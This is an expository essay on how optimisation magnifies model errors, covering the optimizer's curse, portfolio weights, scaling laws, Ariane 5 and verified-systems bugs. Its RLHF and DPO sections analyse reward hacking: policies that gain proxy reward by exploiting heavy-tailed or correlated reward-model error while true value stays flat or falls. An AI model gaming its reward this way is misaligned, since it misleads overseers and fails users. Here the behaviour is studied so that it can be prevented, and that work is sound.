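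## How optimisation magnifies errors in a model

A model with small errors can predict fairly well how one given design will perform but still be unreliable for choosing the best of a thousand, because the design it rates highest is likely to be one it overrates. In LQG control, for example, the controller that is optimal for a plant gain of exactly 1 can make the system unstable at a gain of 1.01. The effect also occurs without feedback or dynamics, even when someone picks the best-looking item from a list.

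### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a city estimates the benefits of three possible bus routes whose true benefits are equal. Each estimate is right on average, with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation *σ*. The estimate for a route chosen at random would also be right on average. But if the city picks the route with the highest estimate, it picks the one with the most favourable error, so the estimate overstates that route's benefit by 0.85*σ* on average.

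The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out the calculation for any number of options. If *F*(*v*) is the probability that a single estimate is at most *v*, the probability that all *n* independent estimates are at most *v* is *F*(*v*)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the highest estimate, and its mean is

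∫ *v* · *n* *F*(*v*)ⁿ⁻¹ *f*(*v*) d*v*

where *f* is the density of a single estimate. For normal errors and options of equal true value, the integral gives these results:

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56*σ* |
| 3 | 0.85*σ* |
| 10 | 1.54*σ* |
| 100 | 2.51*σ* |
| 1,000 | 3.24*σ* |

The direction of the effect doesn't depend on normal errors, equal values or independence. Let *b* be the option that is truly best and *c* the one the decision maker picks because its estimate is highest. The estimate for *c* is at least as high as the estimate for *b*, which is right on average. Since *b*'s true value is at least as high as *c*'s, the estimate for *c* is, on average, at least as high as *c*'s true value. The two are equal on average only if the decision maker never picks an inferior option.

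Real differences between the options reduce the overestimate, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. They simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that a mistake in the simulation had made the overestimates too small. At Δ = 1, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, and its estimate is too high by 0.54 on average, instead of the published 0.22. At Δ = 3, the average overestimate is still 0.07.

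The overestimate is also smaller when the estimates share errors. If all three bus estimates rely on the same forecast of the city's population, an error in that forecast raises or lowers them together and has little effect on which one is chosen.

When all the estimates are equally precise and the city has no other reason to favour a route, the route with the highest estimate is still the best bet, even though that estimate is inflated and the city gets less than it expected. But when some estimates are much less precise than others, picking the highest one favours the routes that the analysts know least about.

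### Correcting the estimates

The Bayesian remedy treats an estimate as evidence and combines it with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before anyone has seen the estimates. Suppose the true values are normally distributed with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the errors have standard deviation *σ*. The expected true value of an option with estimate *v* is then

*m* + (*v* − *m*) · *s*²/(*s*² + *σ*²)

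The formula pulls every estimate towards *m* and pulls imprecise estimates further. With *m* = 0 and *s* = 1, an estimate of 3 with an error of standard deviation 2 shrinks to 0.6, and an estimate of 1.5 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 shrinks to 1.2, so the option with the lower original estimate now ranks first.

The correction also removes the average disappointment, because the corrected value is already the average of the true value given all the estimates, and choosing an option based on those estimates adds no information. With ten options and *s* = *σ* = 1, the highest estimate averages 2.18. The correction halves this to 1.09, which is also the average true value of the chosen option.

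This works only if the prior is right. If the analyst believes *s* is 2 when it is 1, the formula shrinks the winning estimate only to 1.74, so the winner is still worth 0.65 less than expected. If the analyst believes *s* is 0.5, the formula shrinks the estimate to 0.44 and undervalues the winner. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian analysis is arguably especially sensitive to the choice of prior when applied to selected results, and proposes shrinkage specific to each experiment to reduce that sensitivity.

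Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from. One alternative in his notes needs no prior, only a minimum acceptable value and a scale for the error of each estimate. The decision maker picks the option whose estimate could be wrong by the largest multiple of its scale and still meet the minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, the estimate of 3 ± 2 can be wrong by 1.25 times its scale and the estimate of 1.5 ± 0.5 by twice its scale, so the second option wins. With a minimum of 1.2, the multiples are 0.9 and 0.6, so the first option wins. The decision maker therefore has to judge what minimum is acceptable instead of choosing a prior.

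Records of past decisions can supply a prior. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, analysed 5,610 highway projects that California's transport department put out to tender between 2000 and 2014. The department usually chose the lowest bid. The winning bids totalled $24.88 billion, but the department paid $27.65 billion. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attribute 67% of the $2.77 billion overrun to selection and 24% to bids that were too low on average, whether or not they won. Their model does not explain the remaining 9%.

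The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 49% to 82% for selection and 0% to 45% for the general bias. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö estimated the general bias from the 131 projects that attracted a single bid, where the department had nothing to select from. They also assumed that the spread of bids on a project resembled the spread of true costs. If contractors bid differently when they expect competition, the split between selection and general bias could be quite different.

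Their simulations also explain why people tend to blame optimism for such overruns. In one simulation, bias caused 44% of the disappointment, but an ordinary regression on the selected options alone attributed all of it to bias. A method that also used the estimates of the rejected options attributed 49% to bias.

### Optimal portfolios and equal weights

Portfolio optimisation searches all the ways of dividing money among the available assets, and small errors can make the result much worse than a division that ignores the data. Harry Markowitz's mean-variance model, published in 1952, finds the division with the best trade-off between expected return and variance. The optimal weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹*μ*, where *μ* lists the assets' expected returns above the risk-free rate and Σ is the matrix of the returns' variances and covariances. Investors don't know *μ* or Σ, so they have to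 estimate both from past returns.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 versions of this model on seven datasets against a rule that puts an equal share of the money in each asset. An earlier draft, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), *1/N*, shows with two assets how the optimum can go wrong. Both have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the weights are proportional to

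0.09 − 0.99 × 0.08 = 0.0108 and 0.08 − 0.99 × 0.09 = −0.0091

Scaled to add up to 100%, the portfolio weights are 635% and −535%. The investor must sell short more than five times the fund's value in one asset to buy the other.

This portfolio has an estimated return of 14.4% and a standard deviation of 26%, so its estimated Sharpe ratio (the expected return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation) is 0.55. Its true return is still 8%, so its true ratio is 0.31, whereas equal weights would have given 0.40. The error of one percentage point has therefore led the optimiser to choose a portfolio that is both overrated and worse than one chosen without any estimates.

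In the main experiment, DeMiguel and colleagues estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months, held the resulting portfolio for a month, then moved the window forward a month and repeated this to the end of the data. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios from the 2006 draft. The hindsight column gives the ratio the optimal rule would have achieved if the investor had known the averages and covariances of the whole period in advance.

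| Dataset | Optimum with hindsight | Optimum from past data | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International share indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US stocks grouped by size and book value, with four market factors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

With perfect inputs, optimised weights would have achieved twice the ratio of equal weights for the US stock sectors and three times the ratio for the grouped US stocks. With estimated inputs, they did worse than equal weights in both of these datasets and in the dataset of US industries, where the estimated weights ranged from about −3,800,000% to +970,000%.

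None of the 14 models consistently beat equal weights on Sharpe ratio, on a second measure of risk-adjusted return, or on the amount of trading required. One of the Bayesian methods of the kind described above pulled the estimated returns between 31% and 66% of the way towards a common value, depending on the dataset, but its weights remained much closer to the bad weights than to the optimal ones. Models that ignored expected returns and only tried to reduce variance did better, especially when they also banned short selling.

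DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the optimal rule needs. If the investor knows the covariances and estimates only the expected returns, equal weights do better on average when

*N*/*M* > *S*² − *S*ₑ²

Here *N* is the number of assets, *M* is the number of months of data, *S* is the Sharpe ratio of the true optimum and *S*ₑ is that of equal weights. The left side is the loss from estimating *N* expected returns from *M* months of data, and the right side is the gain from a perfect optimum over equal weights. With values based on the US stock market, *S* = 0.15 and *S*ₑ = 0.12, the gain is 0.0081. The optimal rule then needs about 3,090 months of data, or 257 years, for 25 assets and twice as long for 50. Estimating the covariances as well requires slightly more data. DeMiguel and colleagues put the requirement at around 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50.

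These figures depend heavily on the small gap between 0.15 and 0.12. With ratios of 0.40 and 0.20, the same formula gives only about 210 months for 25 assets.

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, replied that the inputs were at fault. They argued that nobody should expect cash to beat shares merely because it did so over the previous five years. They built more than 50,000 portfolios from 13 datasets and handled expected returns in one of three ways: ignoring them and minimising variance, assuming a constant premium for each asset estimated from a long period before the test, or estimating them from all the data available up to each date. The optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) repeated the defence on the website of State Street, a financial firm with which two of them are affiliated.

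The two sides' titles overstate their disagreement. In the formula above, the *N*/*M* penalty doesn't apply to an investor who doesn't estimate expected returns from a short sample, and DeMiguel and colleagues' own tests favoured the models that left those returns out. The two sides disagree about whether more history alone is enough. The 2006 draft reports that an expanding window gave results similar to the fixed one.

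*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the study with data up to 2023. More models beat equal weights than in the original study, but none did so on every dataset, even with growing windows or holding periods of a year. The plain mean-variance rule had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 against 0.19 for equal weights on the 24 size, book-value and factor portfolios, but 0.06 against 0.22 on 11 industry portfolios.

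The optimizer's curse also affects the choice of portfolio rule. A researcher who tries many rules on one dataset and publishes the winner will tend to overrate it. Bowei Li therefore retested 13 rules that other researchers had reported as better than equal weights, using a large number of sampled datasets, and found that none was consistently better.

### The penalty on learned rewards

A reinforcement learning program can search far more options than a fund manager. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The language model is the policy, and the reward model's score is a proxy for what people want. An answer can score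 highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training selects for both.

To limit the damage, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy *π*₀. The training objective becomes

average score − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(*π*/*π*₀) over the answers that the new policy *π* gives. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed and ln 2, about 0.69, if the policy has dropped half of its answers and doubled the probability of the rest. The setting *β* determines how heavily divergence is penalised.

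Pinsker's inequality makes this penalty look like a safety guarantee, because a small divergence seems to imply a small error. The inequality limits the total variation distance between the two policies to √(KL/2). If the reward model's error always lies within an interval of width *R*, changing the policy can raise the average error by at most *R*√(KL/2), which is 0.1*R* at a divergence of 0.02. Normally distributed errors have no such interval, but a similar limit of *σ*√(2KL) applies to them, which is 0.2*σ* at the same divergence.

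### Heavy-tailed error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this reasoning depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. The paper writes the proxy score as *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of an answer and *X* is the error. The error is light-tailed if the probability that it exceeds *t* falls at least exponentially as *t* grows, as it does for the normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

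With light-tailed error that is independent of the true value, the penalty works. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

exp((*V* + *X*)/*β*) = exp(*V*/*β*) · exp(*X*/*β*)

The factor splits into a part for *V* and a part for *X*, so *V* and *X* remain independent, and the first part gives more weight to answers of high true value. If *V* and *X* are both normal, the average true value rises by the variance of *V* divided by *β*, and the average error by the variance of *X* divided by *β*. The score still exaggerates the improvement, as the optimizer's curse predicts, but loosening the penalty improves the answers.

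With heavy-tailed error, a policy can gain as much proxy reward as it likes at almost no divergence. Suppose the error exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³, for *t* above 1. Take the answers whose error exceeds a million, which the starting policy gives with probability 10⁻¹⁸. The new policy gives one of these answers once in every thousand replies and otherwise behaves as before. Its divergence is at most

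0.001 × ln(10¹⁸) ≈ 0.041

but its average error rises by about 1,500. If it instead picks answers whose error exceeds ten billion, once in every 100,000 replies, the divergence falls below 0.0007 and the average error rises by about 150,000. The divergence depends on the logarithm of how rare an answer is, and for heavy-tailed errors the score grows much faster than that logarithm. With normal errors, a divergence of 0.041 could raise the average error by no more than 0.29 standard deviations.

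Such a policy does not benefit its users. If the true value is light-tailed, a tiny divergence from the starting policy can change the average true value only slightly, by the same argument that made the penalty look safe. In the limit, the proxy reward grows without bound while the average true value remains at its starting level.

Kwa and colleagues then adapted a discrete optimisation method to search for text with extreme scores, and measured the tails of existing reward models. The results were consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward might have heavy-tailed error, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world. The proxy reward does have a maximum when a fixed network scores texts of limited length, but that maximum offers little protection if it is a million and ordinary answers score between −5 and 5.

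Light tails aren't enough either, because the error may depend on the true value. Suppose the true value *V* and the error *X* are normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of −0.6. Their covariance is then −1.2. Optimising the penalised score raises the average score by 2.6/*β* but changes the average true value by (1 − 1.2)/*β* = −0.2/*β*. A reward model would have errors of this kind if it overrated long, confident answers and those answers were often wrong.

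Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) observed this kind of decline in practice in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised policies against the smaller models, the large model's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Independent light-tailed errors would not produce that fall.

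### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the same penalised objective in four steps:

1. Assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer *y* has a reward *r*(*y*) and a person prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂))). A reward advantage of 1 means that people choose the better answer 73% of the time.
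2. Maximise the average reward minus *β* times the divergence over all possible policies. The solution is *π*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)/*Z*, where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Solve for the reward, which gives *r*(*y*) = *β* ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) + *β* ln *Z*.
4. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. The unknown *Z* cancels because only differences in reward matter there. What remains is a formula for the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy, and the developer adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

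The first and last steps need the Bradley–Terry model. The second and third need an unrestricted policy class, meaning the policy can give every answer any probability independently of the others. A real network can't do this, because adjusting its weights to make one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others, much as a single weight tied the values of two states in the temporal-difference example. If both assumptions hold and the data are plentiful and varied enough, DPO and RLHF with a perfect reward model lead to the same policy.

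### When people don't follow the Bradley–Terry model

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward. Even with a 99% preference, DPO at *β* = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the other by about 10²⁰. When two answers have been compared only once, the observed preference is always 100%, so an unrestricted policy would move as far as training allows, however large *β* is.

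Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced DPO's loss with a squared error that aims for a fixed, finite gap between the two answers. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, instead added the chi-squared divergence to the penalty. This divergence averages the square of *π*/*π*₀ − 1 over the starting policy's answers, so it rises far more than the KL divergence when rare answers become much likelier. The first heavy-tailed policy above has a KL divergence of 0.041 but a chi-squared divergence of about 10¹². The change takes one line of code in DPO, and they proved that it limits overoptimisation even when the data cover only some of the possible answers well.

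A single reward can also misrepresent a group whose members disagree. Suppose 70% of users find answer A better than answer B by 2 units, the other 30% find B better by 10, and each user follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A wins about 62% of the pooled comparisons, so the fitted reward puts A ahead by 0.48, but B is better by 1.6 units when averaged over all users. More comparisons would only make the 62% estimate more precise, because a comparison records which answer a user prefers and very little about how strongly.

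*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how much average utility alignment methods can lose. It defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, in the worst case. Distortion depends on a number *b* that describes how sharply users' choices respond to differences in utility. Without a divergence penalty, RLHF and DPO both have a distortion of at least about *b* when *b* is large. With the penalty, their distortion can grow exponentially in *b* or have no limit, depending on how the developer samples the pairs for comparison. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, keeps distortion to about *b*/2, the lowest that any method can guarantee. These worst-case results don't show how much utility current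 language models lose.

### When the policy can't represent the reward

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, kept the Bradley–Terry model but dropped the assumption that the policy class is unrestricted. They proved that DPO can then reverse people's preferences, lower the policy's reward and depend strongly on which pairs of answers appear in the data.

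An example with three answers shows all of this. Let the true rewards of A, B and C be 0, 1 and −3, let the starting policy give each a probability of one third, and set *β* to 1. The policy can change only one number, *θ*, which multiplies the three probabilities by 1, e^*θ* and e^(2*θ*) before rescaling them to sum to 1. It therefore can't make B more likely than A without making C even more likely than B.

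If the developer collects unlimited comparisons, spread equally across the three pairs, DPO settles at *θ* = −0.92 and the average reward rises from −0.67 to −0.05. If instead 96% of the comparisons are between A and B, and 2% are from each of the other pairs, DPO settles at *θ* = 0.78. The policy then gives C, the worst answer, 60% of the time, and its average reward falls to −1.52. Every comparison in both datasets follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the second dataset contains plenty of evidence that people dislike C. DPO fits that evidence badly because *θ* alone can't match all three preferences, and the A–B comparisons outweigh the others.

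Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model and exact optimisation can't end up below the starting reward here. Keeping *θ* at zero has no divergence penalty, so any other optimal choice must raise the reward by at least the penalty it incurs. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the DPO loss so that the rewards it fits can differ from those the policy class can express. They report that it outperforms DPO in small decision problems and in training language models.

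That advantage for RLHF depends on an accurate reward model, so RLHF is still exposed to errors that DPO avoids by having no separate reward model. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that either method can perform better, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is more restricted. When the reward model and the policy are restricted in the same way, a version of DPO that collects new comparisons on the policy's own answers during training can outperform both RLHF and standard DPO. Like DAgger in imitation learning, this version collects labels on what the current policy does, so an answer such as C would soon appear in the comparisons once the policy began to favour it.

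## Formulas and verified software used beyond their derived range

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO for a policy that can assign any probability to any answer, and developers then applied it to networks that can't. Engineers also reuse software, fitted rules and machine-checked proofs outside the conditions they were developed for, often because they have worked well so far. The best-documented case is rocket software that flew on one launcher without trouble and then caused the loss of its successor.

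### The first flight of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the European launcher Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 30 seconds after lift-off on its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the conversion of a single number between formats.

Ariane 5 steered by an inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to calculate orientation and speed. It carried two, one active and one as a backup, and their software was nearly the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. Part of that software, the alignment function, finds north and the direction of gravity while the launcher stands on the pad. It also calculates the horizontal bias (BH), which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the measured horizontal velocity. The software converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed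 integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On this flight BH exceeded that limit, and the conversion failed.

Alignment serves no purpose after lift-off. Ariane 4's engineers kept it running for 50 seconds after the system entered flight mode, so that a countdown halted in its last few seconds could restart without a new alignment, which takes at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two launchers would have the same software. Alignment therefore kept running for about the first 40 seconds of Ariane 5's flight.

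The engineers found seven variables whose conversion might cause an error. They protected only four, because they wanted the computer to use no more than 80% of its capacity. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they judged that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of BH on Ariane 4, because the launcher's path in the first 40 seconds can't bring it to the limit. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. If BH grows in proportion to that velocity, a value that reached only a quarter of the limit on Ariane 4 would exceed it on Ariane 5.

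The decision to leave the variables unprotected was right for Ariane 4, but the Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse them, and no justification for the decision in the source code. The project partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, so the supplier's tests didn't cover it.

The backup did not help because it ran the same software on the same flight. It failed first, and the active system failed for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later. A backup protects against random faults such as a broken chip, since two chips rarely break at the same moment, but not against a design error that both units share. The specification nonetheless required the processor to shut down after a software error, as it would after a hardware fault. The active system then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer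 treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and aerodynamic forces broke the launcher apart.

A realistic ground test would have exposed the error. Engineers had planned to include the real inertial systems in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to simulate the systems' output instead, partly because they considered the systems already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

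The board made 14 recommendations. It advised the project to switch off alignment at lift-off, include the trajectory in specifications and test requirements, and run complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible. Sensors should keep sending their best estimate instead of shutting down. Reviewers should identify every implicit assumption about the values of variables, check it against the equipment's limits, and examine the written justifications as closely as the code. The board also thought every critical device should come with a declaration of its operating restrictions, which would have shown that the system wasn't suitable for Ariane 5's trajectory.

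### Two rules for dividing training compute

The limit on BH was a definite number that a reviewer could have looked up. A rule fitted to data usually has no stated limit, and its users can extend it to any size. Developers of large language models did this with a rule for dividing computing power between model size and the amount of training text.

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss measures how poor its predictions are. The model's size is its number of parameters, *N*, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training it on *D* tokens takes about

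*C* = 6*ND*

arithmetic operations. With a fixed budget *C*, a developer who doubles the size of the model must halve the amount of text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, looked for the best division by training models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the loss after *S* training steps was close to

*L* = (*N*꜀/*N*)^0.077 + (*S*꜀/*S*)^0.76

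where *N*꜀ and *S*꜀ are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as training gets longer. With a fixed budget, a larger model gets fewer steps, so the best size is the one at which any further gain from the first term would be cancelled by a loss in the second. Kaplan and colleagues also allowed for the number of tokens per step, which should rise as the loss falls. This calculation made the best model size grow in proportion to *C*^0.71. When they instead picked out the best model at each budget, they got *C*^0.73, which leaves about *C*^0.27 for the data.

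They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links their exponents to the development of very large models such as GPT-3.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different rule after training more than 400 models, with 44 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

where *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove and the other letters are fitted constants. Substituting *D* = *C*/(6*N*) and minimising gives a best model size proportional to *C*^(*β*/(*α* + *β*)). If *α* and *β* are equal, the exponent is 0.5, and parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues found that this was roughly the case, with about 20 tokens for each parameter.

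The two exponents lead to similar choices over a short range and very different ones over a long range:

| Increase in compute | Increase in parameters, exponent 0.73 | Increase in parameters, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 32 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 24,000 times | 1,000 times |

With 1,000 times as much compute, the older rule uses only 6.5 times as much training text, while the newer rule uses 32 times as much. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that dividing compute poorly between model size and training text can do more harm at larger scales, where each extra unit of compute brings a smaller improvement.

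Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with about 70 billion parameters, which outperformed larger models trained with similar compute.

Kaplan and colleagues had warned that their own formulas would eventually contradict each other. Their rule increases the data so slowly that, at some budget, the predicted loss is lower than that amount of data allows. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations), give or take a factor of ten, and said that their rules must break down at or before that point. Two years later, Chinchilla's budget was about 6,800 petaflop-days, so developers were already choosing model sizes within the range of that estimate.

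### Why the two exponents differed

The breakdown that Kaplan and colleagues predicted doesn't explain the disagreement, because their exponent was already too high within the range they had measured. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule was the cause. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model, and developers usually reduce it as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, including runs they evaluated long before the schedule ended.

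Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation by reproducing the older rule and then correcting the method step by step. They used 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and more than 900 training runs. These are their exponents on one of two datasets:

| Method | Exponent for model size |
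|---|---|
| Reproduction of the older method | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computation in the final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The first correction is to include the final layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out of their size count. That layer accounts for roughly 10% of the computation in the larger models but 90% in the smallest. Suppose the best model size really grows 32-fold when compute grows 1,000-fold. If the count misses 90% of the smallest model and 10% of the largest, both increases look nine times as big as they are, at about 285-fold and 9,000-fold. The exponent relating model size to compute then appears to be 0.62 instead of 0.5.

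The second correction concerns the warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. The ideal training run for the smallest models was shorter than this, so the long warmup made them seem to need more text than they did. Most runs also used the same number of tokens per step, which left the small models with only a few hundred steps. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed this last problem, and their mathematical correction for it reduced their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73.

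Learning-rate decay, the explanation Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the last method in the table reached 0.50 without it.

The errors were largest for the smallest models, so they tilted the fitted line, and extending the line to larger models made the resulting error larger. The quality of the fit did not reveal this tilt. On a scale where 1 means every point lies exactly on the line, the reproduction of the older method scored 0.999 and the fully corrected method 0.997.

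### Where the newer rule holds

The newer rule also depends on how researchers count parameters. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the sizes published for the 2022 models differed by up to 15.2% from the sizes implied by their designs. They repeated the fit with three versions of the count, but the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

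They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. When they multiplied every count by the same factor, the best ratio changed but was still constant across budgets. Adding a fixed number to every count did more harm, because it changed small models' counts proportionally more than large ones', which made the best ratio rise or fall with the budget. Leaving out the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, has a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pearce and Song in which including these parameters raised *α* from 0.135 to 0.366. If *β* is 0.37, that change alone lowers the exponent for model size from 0.73 to 0.50.

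Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on the newer rule. They refit the 2022 experiments and showed that the rule withstands considerable errors in the counts. But the largest model in those experiments had 16 billion parameters, and the refitting doesn't test the rule on much larger models or on different kinds of data.

The formula also assumes that the model sees each piece of text only once. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes a 2023 extension for repeated data, which replaces *N* and *D* with smaller "effective" values. Repeated text improves a model less than new text does, so a developer who has run out of new text needs this extension or something like it.

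Even if the fitted formula is right, 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for a developer who wants the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. Once people start using the model, every token it processes costs about 2*N* operations, a third of the cost of a token in training. If the model will process *T* tokens in use, the total cost is

6*ND* + 2*NT*

A smaller model saves on both terms, so the best choice moves towards fewer parameters and more training text. When *α* and *β* are equal, minimising the loss for a fixed total cost multiplies the best number of tokens per parameter by

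(1 + *T*/(3*D*))^(1/*α*)

Suppose *α* is one third and the model processes three times as many tokens in use as in training. The multiplier is then 2³ = 8, so the developer should train on about 160 tokens per parameter instead of 20. This figure is sensitive to *α* and to the forecast of how much people will use the model. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that, because of hardware constraints, researchers usually trained smaller models for longer than their rule advised.

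### Bugs in formally verified systems

In formal verification, developers write a specification of what a program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the code does it. Unlike a fitted rule, the proof covers every case in the specification, however large or unusual. But it assumes that the specification describes what users need, that the checking tools work, and that the rest of the computer behaves as the developers expect.

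In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested these assumptions on three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that must keep their copies of the data consistent, even when a machine crashes or the network loses a message. The computers do this by following a set of rules called a protocol, which is hard to program correctly. The developers of all three systems had proved that their code followed its protocol.

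Fonseca and colleagues read the code and documentation, checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others, and built a tool that disrupted the network and the file system in ways the operating system allows. They spent more than eight months searching for protocol bugs in particular. They found 16 bugs in all:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface with unverified parts | 11 | A server deletes its old backup before it has safely written the new one |
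| Specification | 2 | A check of a photo-sharing program tests the wrong variable and always passes |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool accepts any program if the prover crashes |

The shim layer is the interface code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. It is only a few hundred lines long, but it had 11 bugs, nine of which could make servers crash or hang. In Chapar, the verified algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the shim layer sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated message could overwrite new data with old, and a lost one could prevent users from ever seeing an update.

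One bug was in code that a tool had generated from a verified program. Verdi's function for bringing a lagging server up to date called itself once for every missing entry, and it ran out of memory when the server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof showed that the function returned the right answer, but it didn't cover memory use.

The specification bugs didn't make the existing systems misbehave, but they weakened the proofs' guarantees. IronFleet's code correctly executed a request only once, even if a user sent it twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't require it. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug.

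The bugs in the tools were potentially more serious, since they could invalidate any proof. IronFleet's build tool missed the error message that appeared when the prover crashed, so it reported success and produced a working program from unverified code. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because its developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three verified systems, and they don't conclude that verification failed. When they sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, 12 of the 555 confirmed bugs were in the protocol, and every system had at least one of these. They caution against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems had many more features and users, and finding no protocol bugs in eight months doesn't prove that there are none. But the proofs did cover the protocols,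 and experienced teams still make protocol errors without proofs.

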